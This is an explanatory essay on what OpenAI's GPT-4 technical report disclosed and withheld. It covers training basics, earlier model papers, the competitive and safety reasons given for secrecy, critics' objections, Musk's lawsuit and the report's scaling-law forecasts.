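# What the GPT-4 technical report disclosed and what it withheld

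## The report and the background needed to read it

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, released it on 14 March 2023. GPT-4 could take both images and text as input, but at launch customers could use only text. Paying ChatGPT subscribers had access immediately, and software developers could join a waiting list for the API, a connection through which their own programs send prompts to the model. OpenAI did not offer the model for download.

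OpenAI released three documents with GPT-4. A launch post on its website summarised what the model could do, how OpenAI had trained it and what access would cost. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (Achiam, Adler and colleagues, 2023), "the report" for short, is the document researchers usually cite. The third, *GPT-4 System Card*, describes the risks OpenAI found in the model and the steps it took before release. OpenAI published the system card both as a separate file and as part of the report, which confuses many first-time readers. On the evening of the launch, the programmer Willison (2023) listed the report on his blog as a 98-page PDF. The system card fills the last 60 pages, starting on page 39.

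The rest of the report takes up 38 pages. The body covers the document's scope, forecasts of GPT-4's performance based on smaller training runs, test results, limitations, and risks. Credits and references follow, then appendices on how staff ran the exams, how they looked for leaked test questions, and how the model handled translated questions and pictures. In a short passage near the start, OpenAI declines to describe how it built the model, citing competition and safety.

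OpenAI posted the report to arXiv, a public server for research papers, on 15 March 2023, with the company as sole author. It revised the report five times, on 16 and 27 March 2023, 19 December 2023, and 1 and 4 March 2024. The comment field of the arXiv record lists an updated author list, corrected names and an added citation. The author list now has 280 people. The 27 March file is about 4 per cent larger than the others, and the record contains no explanation for the difference. As far as the record shows, version 6 is the March 2023 document with its authors named.

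### How developers make a model of this kind

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are common words, fragments of rarer words and punctuation marks. The long-context version of GPT-4 could handle up to 32,768 tokens at once. OpenAI equated this with about 50 pages, which works out to about 650 tokens per page.

The model consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and an architecture, the fixed scheme for combining those numbers with the incoming tokens. Achiam and colleagues call GPT-4 "Transformer-based". The Transformer, an architecture that Google researchers introduced in 2017, is a stack of layers. Each layer mixes information between the positions in the text and then processes every position separately. Nearly all large language models of the period used some form of it, so readers learn little about GPT-4's design from the label. It doesn't specify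 how many layers there are, how wide they are, or how many parameters they hold.

The top of the stack outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Suppose the text so far is "She put the kettle on the", and the model gives "stove" a probability of 1/2, "hob" 1/8 and "table" 1/32. The loss is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gave the token that came next. If the document continues with "stove", the loss is 1 bit. If it continues with "hob", the loss is 3 bits, and with "table" it is 5. An untrained model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the size GPT-2 used, would have a loss of 15.6 bits on every token. Researchers average the loss over a long stretch of text that the model did not train on, and a lower average is better. The average never reaches zero, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

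Pre-training is this exercise on an enormous scale. The computer runs a batch of text through the model, measures the loss, works out which way each parameter should change to lower the loss, and shifts every parameter slightly that way. Then it takes the next batch.

The total number of arithmetic operations is the training compute, and a simple rule estimates it. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper on GPT-3, counted six operations per parameter per training token: one multiplication and one addition on the way forward through the model, and twice as many on the way back, when the computer works out the adjustments. With N parameters and D tokens,

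C ≈ 6 × N × D.

For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, this gives 3.15 × 10²³ operations, close to the paper's own figure of 3.14 × 10²³. The rule helps anyone studying a model whose makers disclose little, because any two of the three quantities are enough to calculate the third.

The rule assumes that every token passes through every parameter, which is not true in a mixture of experts. Some or all layers of such a model contain several parallel blocks, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. For example, a layer with eight experts of one billion parameters each, two of which handle any given token, stores eight billion expert parameters but uses only two billion at a time. Memory needs depend on the total number of parameters, while compute depends on the number used per token. A figure for model size can therefore mislead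 by a factor of several if it doesn't specify which of the two is being counted.

Pre-training produces a base model, which continues documents and does not reliably answer questions. OpenAI described the data behind GPT-4's base model as a web-scale corpus that includes correct and incorrect solutions to math problems, as well as weak and strong reasoning. When given a question, such a model may produce a good answer, a bad one, or more questions in the same style. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant.

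For this OpenAI used RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback. The company had published its method a year earlier, in Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, the paper on a set of models called InstructGPT. The work went in three stages:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 further to imitate them.
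2. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. From the rankings the team trained a second network, the reward model, which gives any answer a score. The chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is, on the model's assumption, 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r is the score. Equal scores mean 50 per cent; a lead of two points means 88 per cent.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model of the first stage. For a prompt x and an answer y, the quantity to maximise was r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)), where π is the probability that the current model gives the answer, π₀ the probability that the first-stage model gives it, and β a small constant. Without the penalty, the language model tends to drift towards strange text that happens to please the reward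 model.

How much each stage of training contributes to GPT-4's ability matters for interpreting its test scores. OpenAI attributed the capabilities mainly to pre-training and wrote that RLHF does not improve exam results, and lowers them unless developers work to prevent it. Post-training changes how useful the model is to users. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters.

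### Five facts needed to reproduce a model

A well-funded team that wanted to build its own equivalent of such a model would need to know:

1. **Architecture and size.** The number of layers, their width, the number of parameters, and, for a mixture of experts, how many of the parameters each token uses.
2. **Data.** The sources, the number of tokens from each, the filtering, and how often each source recurs in training.
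3. **Compute and hardware.** The total number of operations, and the type and number of chips.
4. **Optimisation settings.** The batch size, the size of the parameter adjustments (the learning rate) and how it changes over the run, and the constants of the training algorithm.
5. **Post-training recipe.** The human demonstrations and rankings, the reward models, and the settings of the reinforcement learning.

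A team with all five would get a model of similar quality, not an identical copy, because training involves chance. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without knowing any of the five, and a company can publish all five without releasing the weights. OpenAI's earlier releases fall at different points between these two cases, and each came with a paper that outsiders can check against the list.

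### What OpenAI published about earlier models

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) is the paper on GPT-2. It compares with the papers on GPT-3 and InstructGPT as follows.

| | GPT-2 (2019) | GPT-3 (2020) | InstructGPT (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and size | Four sizes, the largest with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters | Eight sizes, the largest with 96 layers and 175 billion parameters | GPT-3's architecture at 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters; reward model of 6 billion |
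| Data | About 8 million web pages (40 GB of text), chosen through links on the forum site Reddit | Five sources, with token counts and shares | About 13,000, 33,000 and 31,000 prompts for the three stages |
| Compute and hardware | Not given | 3.14 × 10²³ operations, on Nvidia V100 chips in a Microsoft cluster; number of chips not given | 4.9 petaflop/s-days for imitation and 60 for reinforcement learning, at the largest size |
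| Optimisation settings | Batch size, but no learning rate | Batch size, learning rate and schedule | Learning rates, batch sizes, penalty constants |
| Post-training recipe | No such stage | No such stage | All three stages, with the instructions to contractors |

OpenAI had earlier withheld parts of GPT-2 on safety grounds. In February 2019 it published the paper and the smallest model, with 124 million parameters, but kept back the larger weights, the training code and the data. It feared that people would use the full model to generate misleading news, impersonate others online and automate spam. It also cited its 2018 charter, in which it had predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing. It released the larger models in stages, with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November, when it reported that it had seen no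 strong evidence of misuse so far.

By then a replica already existed. In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two computer scientists from Brown University, released a model of the same size, trained on a similar collection of web pages with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They did this without a learning rate or compute figure from OpenAI. The staged release therefore delayed replication by some months at most, because the paper had disclosed the design and the data collection method. The replica also shows that a missing item on the list is not always a serious obstacle, since competent engineers can find a workable learning rate by trial on small models.

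For GPT-3 the disclosure was much fuller, and it included the composition of the data:

| Source | Tokens (billions) | Share of training mix | Passes through the source during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (web pages, filtered) | 410 | 60% | 0.44 |
| WebText2 (pages linked from Reddit) | 19 | 22% | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 12 | 8% | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 55 | 8% | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia | 3 | 3% | 3.4 |

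Brown and colleagues had far more Common Crawl text than they could use, and the table shows that they chose to train on less than half of it while repeating the sources they thought better. The table is also detailed enough for a reader to catch slips. A 22 per cent share of 300 billion tokens is 66 billion, which is about three and a half passes through WebText2, not the 2.9 listed, and rounding does not account for the gap. But Brown and colleagues described Books1 and Books2 only as "internet-based books corpora", so no outsider could rebuild those 67 billion tokens from the paper.

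OpenAI did not release GPT-3's weights and instead sold access through its API from 2020. This time replication required the resources of a large organisation. In 2022 researchers at Meta published *OPT: Open Pre-trained Transformer Language Models*, which describes a family of models built to roughly match GPT-3 in size and performance. They took most of the architecture and settings from the GPT-3 paper, assembled their own data, and trained the largest model on 992 Nvidia A100 chips. Their work is fairly good evidence that the GPT-3 paper contained enough detail to work from, at least for a team with that much hardware.

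The InstructGPT paper supplied the fifth item, which the two earlier models had not needed. According to its figures, the imitation and reinforcement learning stages together took less than 2 per cent of the compute used to pre-train GPT-3, which was 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one such unit is a day's work at 10¹⁵ operations per second). Human labour, from about 40 contractors, was the expensive part. OpenAI did not publish most of the rankings or the prompts, many of which came from customers' use of its API, so outsiders again had the procedure without the data.

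OpenAI had begun to disclose less about its models before GPT-4. It published no technical paper on GPT-3.5, the family of models behind the first version of ChatGPT in November 2022, and gave neither its parameter count nor its training compute. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-4 launch post that it had trained GPT-3.5 a year earlier as a first "test run" of a rebuilt training system, on a supercomputer it had designed with Microsoft's cloud division, Azure.

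## What OpenAI refused to disclose and why

OpenAI states its refusal in the report's two-paragraph second section. It describes GPT-4 in two sentences, lists what it is leaving out, gives two reasons, and promises to share more with some outsiders later. Several phrases in the section are vaguer than they first appear.

### The wording of the refusal

The GPT-4 Technical Report describes GPT-4 as a "Transformer-style" model trained to predict the next token. OpenAI trained it on "publicly available data (such as internet data)" and data licensed from other companies, then fine-tuned it with RLHF.

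The "Transformer-style" label leaves open whether GPT-4 is a mixture of experts. "Publicly available" means only that OpenAI could easily get the text, which may still be under copyright. The term covers newspaper articles on open web pages and, arguably, pirated novels that anyone can download. The mention of licensed data is new, since OpenAI described none of the five sources it listed for GPT-3 that way. But OpenAI named no supplier and gave no quantities, so licensed text could be one per cent of the total or half of it.

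The GPT-4 Technical Report withholds details of the architecture, including model size, as well as the hardware, training compute, "dataset construction, training method, or similar". These items cover all five things a team would need to reproduce a model, since training method includes both the optimisation settings and the post-training recipe. The phrase "or similar" could cover almost anything else.

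A model's training compute is roughly six times its number of parameters times its number of training tokens (C ≈ 6ND), so anyone who knew GPT-4's compute and token count could have estimated its size. OpenAI withheld all three. The two charts that compare GPT-4 with smaller models show training compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so a reader can see that a small run used a thousandth of GPT-4's compute but not how much either used.

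The report discloses slightly more about dataset construction than this passage suggests. Achiam and colleagues later mention that they included part of the training set of GSM-8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems, in the pre-training data, and that portions of BIG-bench, another collection of test questions, got in by accident. OpenAI presumably disclosed this because the benchmark results would have been misleading otherwise. The pattern suggests that it was willing to share what readers need to interpret a test score, but not the details an engineer would need to build a model.

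The GPT-4 Technical Report gives its two reasons in half a sentence: "the competitive landscape" and "the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4". It doesn't rank them or explain which of the omitted facts would be dangerous or how.

In the second paragraph, OpenAI says it is committed to independent auditing and plans to give further technical details to "additional third parties", who would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. The word "additional" seems to imply that some third parties already had such details, though the passage names none. OpenAI set no date for sharing the details and did not promise to follow the advice or publish it.

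### The competitive argument

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, explained the decision to several interviewers. The fullest account was Vincent's *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*, published on the technology site The Verge the day after the launch. Vincent quoted Sutskever as calling both reasons self-evident. Sutskever began with competition, saying that building GPT-4 had occupied nearly all of OpenAI for a very long time and that many companies wanted to do the same thing. He saw the secrecy as a sign of a maturing field. He gave Fortune magazine much the same answer in Kahn (2023), *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe’*, saying that OpenAI did not want commercial rivals to replicate its achievement quickly.

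Finding out which design, data and settings work is expensive, because many of the answers come from training runs that disappoint. Copying published answers is much cheaper, and the argument for withholding them depends on that difference. Meta's OPT, built largely from the GPT-3 paper, was a recent example of such copying. OpenAI also needed income. In the transcript of Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI*, published in April 2023, Sutskever explained that large neural networks require very costly data centres, and that it is hard to raise the money from donors, who never get it back. A lab that funds its research by selling access to a model has an ordinary commercial reason to protect the model's design.

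It is less clear how long the secrecy stays valuable. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, from about March 2025, the interviewer spoke of many state-of-the-art models at around GPT-4's level. Altman expected that all but the most advanced models would soon become commodities. If he was right, GPT-4's parameter count was of little use to a rival by then, unless OpenAI was still using the same methods in newer models. Competition explains the refusal in March 2023 better than it would explain keeping the same facts secret years later.

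Vincent also asked why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing research. In 2015 its founders had written that they would "freely collaborate" with others and build value for everyone, not just shareholders. "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong," Sutskever replied. He thought it made no sense to open-source artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, if it was going to be extremely powerful. He expected this to be obvious to everyone within a few years.

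This answers a somewhat different question from the one Vincent asked. Open-sourcing a model usually means publishing its weights so that anyone can run it. OpenAI had withheld GPT-3's weights too, but it disclosed the parameter count, so a reason to withhold weights isn't by itself a reason to withhold a parameter count. Sutskever would also have to assume that a good enough description lets somebody else build the model and then use or release it as they please. Few besides organisations with thousands of chips could plausibly do that.

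### The safety argument

Sutskever told Vincent that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". He told Kahn that limiting information would matter for safety in the future, once models had capabilities that could easily do great harm. When an interviewer at Stanford asked whether safety or money had driven the decision to close the models, Sutskever answered that capabilities were not yet high enough for safety to be the reason, and that "right now, it is indeed the competitive phase". His example of a future capability that would be irresponsible to open-source was an AI that could set up and run a biological research laboratory by itself, including the paperwork and the hiring.

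On three occasions within about six weeks, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, put competition ahead of safety as the reason for withholding details about GPT-4. The GPT-4 Technical Report gives the two reasons together, so anyone who relies only on the report will give safety more weight than Sutskever did.

Sutskever argued for withholding research on safety grounds before OpenAI had a product to protect. In January 2016, a few weeks after OpenAI's founding, he sent his co-founders an email, later published by OpenAI (2024), about a hard takeoff, a scenario in which an AI becomes vastly more capable in a short time. He worried that if OpenAI published everything, an unscrupulous group with an overwhelming amount of hardware could use it to build an unsafe system. He concluded that it would make sense to "start being less open" as AI came closer, and that it was fine not to share the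 science.

The same email shows that Sutskever had expected the openness to end, which is hard to reconcile with "we were wrong". OpenAI's quotation also omits the next clause, printed by VentureBeat, in which he called sharing everything the right strategy for the short and possibly medium term, "for recruitment purposes". On that evidence, openness was at least partly a way of hiring researchers.

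The table below applies the general worry about publication to the particular facts that OpenAI withheld. It gives a rough judgement of how useful each fact would be to three kinds of people. The misuser in the second column has an account and bad intentions but no supercomputer.

| Withheld fact | Misuser | Rival developer | Outside auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and size | Almost no use, since prompts work the same way whatever the size | Very useful; saves costly experiments | Useful for comparing methods and running costs |
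| Hardware and training compute | Almost no use | Useful as a guide to the budget | Very useful for estimating energy use and comparing models fairly |
| Dataset construction | Slightly useful as a hint about which dangerous subjects the text covers | Very useful; good selection and filtering take long trial | Very useful for finding leaked test questions, private information and gaps |
| Optimisation settings | No use | Very useful | Slightly useful |
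| Post-training recipe | Useful if it shows how OpenAI trained refusals and so how to get round them | Very useful | Very useful for seeing whose rules and preferences shaped the answers |

A misuser gains little from most rows of the table, except the post-training recipe, and even there a patient user can learn a lot by trying prompts. Safety justifies withholding everything only if the misuser can afford to train a model of GPT-4's size, as a hostile government might. Such an actor would gain everything the table lists for a rival. Sutskever's email is about this kind of actor, for whom safety and competition are both reasons to withhold the same facts.

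A defender of the refusal could add that secrecy has to begin before a dangerous model exists, because methods carry over from one model to the next and a published paper can't be recalled. That is a reasonable argument for withholding the optimisation settings or architectural details. But safety hardly justifies withholding the total energy used or a rough breakdown of the data into web pages, books, code and licensed text, since these facts would help an auditor a lot and a hostile government very little. Competition might still be a reason to withhold them.

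### The critics and the best replies to them

In one of the most widely quoted complaints, Ben Schmidt, an executive at the AI company Nomic AI, wrote on Twitter that "we can call it shut on 'Open' AI", because OpenAI had proudly declared that it was disclosing nothing about the contents of its training set. Schmidt slightly overstated this, since OpenAI did mention public and licensed data. He argued more fully in Vincent's article that to use a model safely, people need to know what it has learned from and what assumptions come with that, so they can decide where it won't work. He compared such a model to a self-driving car with no experience of snow, which he wouldn't trust in a snowy climate.

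Schmidt's point holds even though users can test GPT-4 themselves, because testing only finds the failures that somebody thinks of testing for. An inventory of the training text would help people decide where to look. If the text contained very little Welsh law, for example, a Welsh solicitor would want to know before relying on the answers. Schmidt may have overestimated how much a list of sources would settle, however. Nobody can predict from such a list exactly what a model will do, and a hospital that wants GPT-4 to summarise case notes will learn more from trying it on a few hundred of its own notes than from the list.

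William Falcon, chief executive of the software company Lightning AI, accepted OpenAI's right to keep business secrets, but he worried about the precedent it set and feared that researchers who didn't know how the model worked couldn't propose fixes when it went wrong. OpenAI did let some academic and research institutions use its systems to study such problems, and with GPT-4 it released Evals, a free program for writing and running tests. Sutskever conceded to Vincent that it would be good for more people to study the models. But researchers with this kind of access can only report faults. They can't find the causes in the data or test repairs, and they need the company's permission to study the models at all.

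Other researchers objected to the report on scientific grounds. Analytics India Magazine's *Stop Questioning OpenAI’s Open-Source Policy* reported their view that the point of a research paper is to let others reproduce the work. One of them asked what knowledge researchers gained from it. In the report's benchmark table, GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, while the best earlier language model tested in a similar way scored 70.7 per cent. Without knowing GPT-4's size, data or compute, outsiders can't tell how much of that roughly 16-point gain came from better methods and how much from spending more. A university group can't use GPT-4 as a baseline to find out whether its own technique is an improvement, because it can't match the conditions.

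OpenAI's best reply is that almost nobody could have reproduced GPT-4 even with full instructions. Matching GPT-3 had already taken a company as large as Meta. This is a fair answer to the demand for strict reproducibility, but it doesn't address baselines, since a researcher needs only a few numbers to interpret a comparison and can do so without training anything. OpenAI also chose to call the document a technical report, a looser form than a journal article, but this is a weak defence given how often researchers cite it as if it were an article.

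Finally, some observers suspected that OpenAI was withholding details of its training data to avoid lawsuits. Artists and the photo agency Getty Images were already suing companies that made image generators over the data used to train them. Vincent raised this with Sutskever, who replied that "training data is technology" and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason as the number of parameters. Sutskever did not reply when Vincent then asked whether OpenAI could state definitively that the data contained no pirated material.

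Sutskever's comparison with parameters is a decent argument. No copyright holder can sue over a parameter count, yet OpenAI withheld that too, so competition alone could explain both decisions. But OpenAI could also have had a legal reason, which would apply especially to the data. His silence on piracy is weak evidence either way. A lawyer would probably advise an executive not to answer such a question even if the data contained no pirated material, because a definite denial covering an enormous amount of web text would be risky. OpenAI has since faced the question in copyright suits and under disclosure laws, where it is harder to stay silent.

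Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, differed from the other critics. She told Vincent that OpenAI had good reasons to withhold information, but she objected to individual companies making that decision. She wanted agreed rules, and a larger role for independent third parties in examining risky models and deciding whether to release them. She also worried about the concentration of power, which Sutskever, speaking at Stanford, called the main argument for open-sourcing AI.

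Her position fits the pattern in the table better than either full publication or full secrecy. If an independent body could examine the training data in confidence, it could check for private information and leaked test questions without giving rivals any information. OpenAI's promise to share further details with third parties vaguely resembled this arrangement, but OpenAI would choose the third parties and make the final decision.

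### What Musk's lawsuit revealed about motive

OpenAI's reasons for secrecy became a legal question a year after the launch, when Elon Musk sued the company, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, in a California court on 29 February 2024. Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, alleged in *Complaint* (Musk, 2024) that the founders had agreed to keep the technology open, subject only to safety concerns, and never to keep it secret "for proprietary commercial reasons". Such an agreement would have allowed OpenAI to withhold GPT-4's design for safety but not for profit.

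Musk claimed that the secrecy was "primarily driven by commercial considerations, not safety". He contrasted it with the detailed paper on GPT-3, which had allowed others to build similar models. But he made the claim "on information and belief", the legal phrase for something a plaintiff thinks is true but cannot yet prove, and the complaint cites no internal document about the decision. In a later complaint, which HackerNoon reprinted, Musk, who by then owned a competing company, xAI, argued instead that OpenAI and Microsoft, its main investor, stood to make a fortune from selling the technology and couldn't do so if they gave it away. That is probably true, but anyone could have made the same argument when the report came out in March 2023.

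Musk's best document was OpenAI's certificate of incorporation from December 2015, which states that the corporation "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". The words "when applicable" give OpenAI a lot of discretion. OpenAI answered with a 2016 email in which Sutskever wrote about becoming less open, and Musk replied "Yup". That reply weakens Musk's account of the founding, but it doesn't show what anyone at OpenAI was thinking about GPT-4 seven years later.

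The case reached a federal jury in Oakland in April 2026. In his opening statement, William Savitt, a lawyer for OpenAI, told the jurors that there was no record of a promise to Musk to open-source everything (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). According to *Live updates*, courtroom notes from the local television station KTVU, a lawyer said in closing arguments that OpenAI had removed the "open source" wording from its certificate in 2022 to avoid speeding up its competitors. If the notes are right, OpenAI had dropped the formal commitment before GPT-4 came out. But they are a reporter's paraphrase of a lawyer's speech, and the judge had told the jury that lawyers' statements are not facts. The stated reason is also ambiguous, because a company might avoid helping competitors to protect its income or because it fears that a faster race would be more dangerous.

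The jury did not have to choose between those readings, because it found unanimously on 18 May 2026 that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted the finding and dismissed his claims the same day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026). Musk said he would appeal. The verdict therefore supports neither side on why OpenAI kept GPT-4's design secret. Sutskever's interviews from 2023 are better evidence than anything the lawyers said. He put competition first three times, even though he had every reason to put safety first, since it is the more attractive motive.

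### OpenAI's position after 2023

By 2025 Altman spoke about openness very differently from Sutskever. A Stratechery interviewer recalled OpenAI's fears about GPT-2 and asked why the company should still be so careful about releases. Altman conceded that OpenAI had been "too conservative in the past" but defended a little caution when the risks are unknown. He also thought AI would spread everywhere, so it would matter little whose model did something bad. That prediction undercuts much of the safety case for one company's secrecy, because withholding a method protects nobody if others have found it independently.

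Competition had also begun to push OpenAI toward openness. OpenAI had been hiding its models' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, attracted enormous attention with a free model that showed its reasoning to everyone. Altman admitted that by keeping the feature hidden, OpenAI had left room for someone else to go viral. Asked whether OpenAI should make its own models freely available, he said "directionally" it should.

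In August 2025 OpenAI released the gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download. Anyone with a model's weights can read off its architecture and count its parameters, so for these models OpenAI disclosed the first item on its 2023 list of withheld details. The weights don't reveal the training data or compute, and the release didn't disclose GPT-4's design. Sutskever, who had left OpenAI by then, had predicted that within a few years everyone would see that open-sourcing AI was unwise, but the company was now open-sourcing some of its models.

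Most of what OpenAI has revealed about GPT-4 itself has come in conversation. The day after the launch, Kahn reported several details that the GPT-4 Technical Report had left out. Jakub Pachocki, a researcher at OpenAI, attributed part of GPT-4's greater accuracy to its larger size and the larger amount of pre-training data. Ryan Lowe, who helped to lead the company's alignment team, said that OpenAI had spent about six months fine-tuning the model after pre-training, using feedback that came partly from ChatGPT users. OpenAI also trained the model to invent fewer facts, using simulated conversations that GPT-4 had generated. Sutskever gave less detail when Kahn asked how OpenAI had reduced the inventions, saying, "We just teach it not to hallucinate." These remarks touch on the withheld subjects but don't give the model's size or the amount of data, and an engineer could have guessed most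 of them.

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI kept its promise to share details with third parties, because it named no recipients and set no deadline. Before the launch, it gave early access to the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI, so that it could test the model. That let outsiders examine what GPT-4 does, but such testing doesn't reveal how many parameters it has or what text it was trained on. Musk alleged that Microsoft knew the internal details, and in his later complaint, which covers models up to May 2024, he claimed that nobody else outside OpenAI did. He offered no proof of this. Even if he was right, Microsoft was selling products built on GPT-4 and could hardly give disinterested advice on whether to publish its design.

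## Forecasting GPT-4's performance from smaller training runs

OpenAI disclosed more about how it predicted GPT-4's performance than about how it built the model. According to the report's abstract, OpenAI accurately predicted some aspects of that performance from models trained with no more than 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute. This claim covers two experiments. In one, OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most 1/10,000 of its compute. In the other, it forecast how often GPT-4 would solve certain programming problems, using runs with up to 1/1,000 of that compute.

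Later papers have confused the two in the opposite direction. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) credited OpenAI with predicting task performance from less than 1/10,000 of the compute, and a survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), gives the same fraction for GPT-4's performance in general. OpenAI claimed that fraction only for loss, which is easier to predict than task performance.

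| | Loss forecast | Coding forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Average loss on OpenAI's own program code | Mean log pass rate on part of HumanEval, a set of Python problems |
| Largest small run | 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute | 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute |
| Formula | L(C) = aC^b + c | −(mean log pass rate) = αC^−k |
| Timing | Shortly after GPT-4's training began | Before training ended, using only information from before it began |
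| Published result | One chart | One chart, for one of six groups of problems |

An engineer can try a hundred learning rates on a small model, but Achiam and colleagues explain that a run as large as GPT-4's doesn't allow much tuning of that kind. OpenAI therefore wanted training methods that behave the same way at every size, and the forecasts tested whether it had them. A final loss well above the prediction would have meant that something had gone wrong as OpenAI scaled up the model. The report's references include Tensor Programs V, a paper about carrying settings over from small models to large ones, though OpenAI doesn't say whether it used the method.

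### Predicting the loss

OpenAI fitted this formula to its small runs:

L(C) = aC^b + c

In the formula L(C) = aC^b + c, L is the final loss and C is the training compute, which the chart gives as a fraction of GPT-4's. The constant c is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute removes, because some text can't be predicted with certainty, such as whether a programmer will call a variable "total" or "sum". The exponent b is negative, so the term aC^b shrinks as compute grows. For GPT-4, C is 1 and the term equals a, so a is the predicted amount by which GPT-4's loss exceeds c.

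An example with invented numbers shows why c matters. Let a = 0.2, b = −0.1 and c = 1. A run with 10^−10 of GPT-4's compute then has a loss of 3.0, a run with 10^−4 has 1.50, and GPT-4 has 1.20. A pure power law, which leaves out c, would predict 0.95 for GPT-4 if fitted to the two smaller runs. That is impossible because it is below the floor of 1. Detecting the floor takes at least three runs, because a curve can pass through two points exactly with or without c.

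The same example shows how errors grow. Suppose the third run uses 10^−7 of GPT-4's compute and has a loss of 2.00, and the largest small run happens to come out at 1.51 instead of 1.50. The fitted formula now gives about 1.22 for GPT-4, so an error of 0.01 has become one of 0.02. On a chart showing losses from 1.2 to 3.0, the 0.02 error would be about one per cent of the height, which is too small to notice.

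The horizontal axis of OpenAI's chart runs from 10^−10 to 1. The small runs lie in the first six of those ten orders of magnitude, and a dotted line extends the fit across the remaining four to GPT-4. GPT-4's point appears to be on the line. The report calls the prediction's accuracy high but gives no figure for it.

OpenAI used its internal codebase as the test text, having kept it out of the training data. Private code was a sensible choice because almost any public text might have a copy in a web-scale training set. But outsiders cannot repeat the measurement or use it to compare GPT-4's loss with that of another company's model. A low loss on code is also weak evidence of how well the model handles law or medicine.

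OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss shortly after the training run started, without using any partial results from it. Loss usually falls along a fairly smooth curve during training, so forecasting it from GPT-4's own first weeks of training would have been much easier.

By 2023 researchers already knew that loss tends to follow power laws, and OpenAI took its formula from earlier work. The harder part was probably getting small runs consistent enough to show the trend. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) fitted loss laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on a model of 268 million. With 4 combinations of training settings at each size, it found no law. With 16 it still couldn't estimate one reliably, with 64 the law was visible but extrapolated poorly, and only with 256 was it accurate. The smaller models were more sensitive to these settings.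 At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of the settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million.

On that evidence, OpenAI either searched very thoroughly at small model sizes or had a good rule for choosing settings. The chart doesn't reveal the details of any such search or rule, either of which would have been very useful to a competitor.

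A trend that fits small models may not hold for larger ones. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues, 2026) compared training algorithms on models of 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters and found that some with similar results at small sizes differed at larger ones. It also fitted loss with two power-law terms plus a floor, whereas OpenAI used one power-law term plus a floor. GPT-4's place on a single-term curve is therefore decent evidence that its training went as planned, but it isn't evidence about architecture, because small mixture-of-experts models could produce a smooth curve as easily as ordinary ones.

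### Predicting the coding pass rate

It is hard to tell from loss what a model can do, so OpenAI also tried to forecast a result on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. For each problem, the model reads a description and writes a Python function, which a computer runs against tests. The pass rate for a problem is the share of the model's attempts that pass the tests.

The law OpenAI fitted was

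−E_P[log(pass_rate(C))] = α·C^−k

where E_P means the average over a set P of problems, and α and k are positive constants. The logarithm of a fraction is negative, so the minus sign makes the whole quantity positive, and lower is better. It reaches zero only when every attempt at every problem succeeds. Unlike the loss formula, this one has no irreducible term. It implies that a model with enough compute would never fail.

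Averaging the logarithms of pass rates gives a very different result from an ordinary test score. The table illustrates this with invented pass rates on a two-problem test, using natural logarithms.

| Pass rates | Average score | −(mean log pass rate) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.01 | 45.5% | 2.36 |
| 0.90 and 0.02 | 46.0% | 2.01 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 50.0% | 2.31 |
| 0.095 and 0.095 | 9.5% | 2.35 |

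Doubling the pass rate on the hard problem barely changes the score but changes OpenAI's measure a lot, while improving on the easy problem changes the score a lot but barely changes the measure. The first and last rows have almost the same mean log pass rate, though one score is nearly five times the other. A correct forecast of this measure therefore does not predict the score. OpenAI reports in its benchmark table that GPT-4 scored 67.0 per cent on HumanEval, but it published no prediction of that number.

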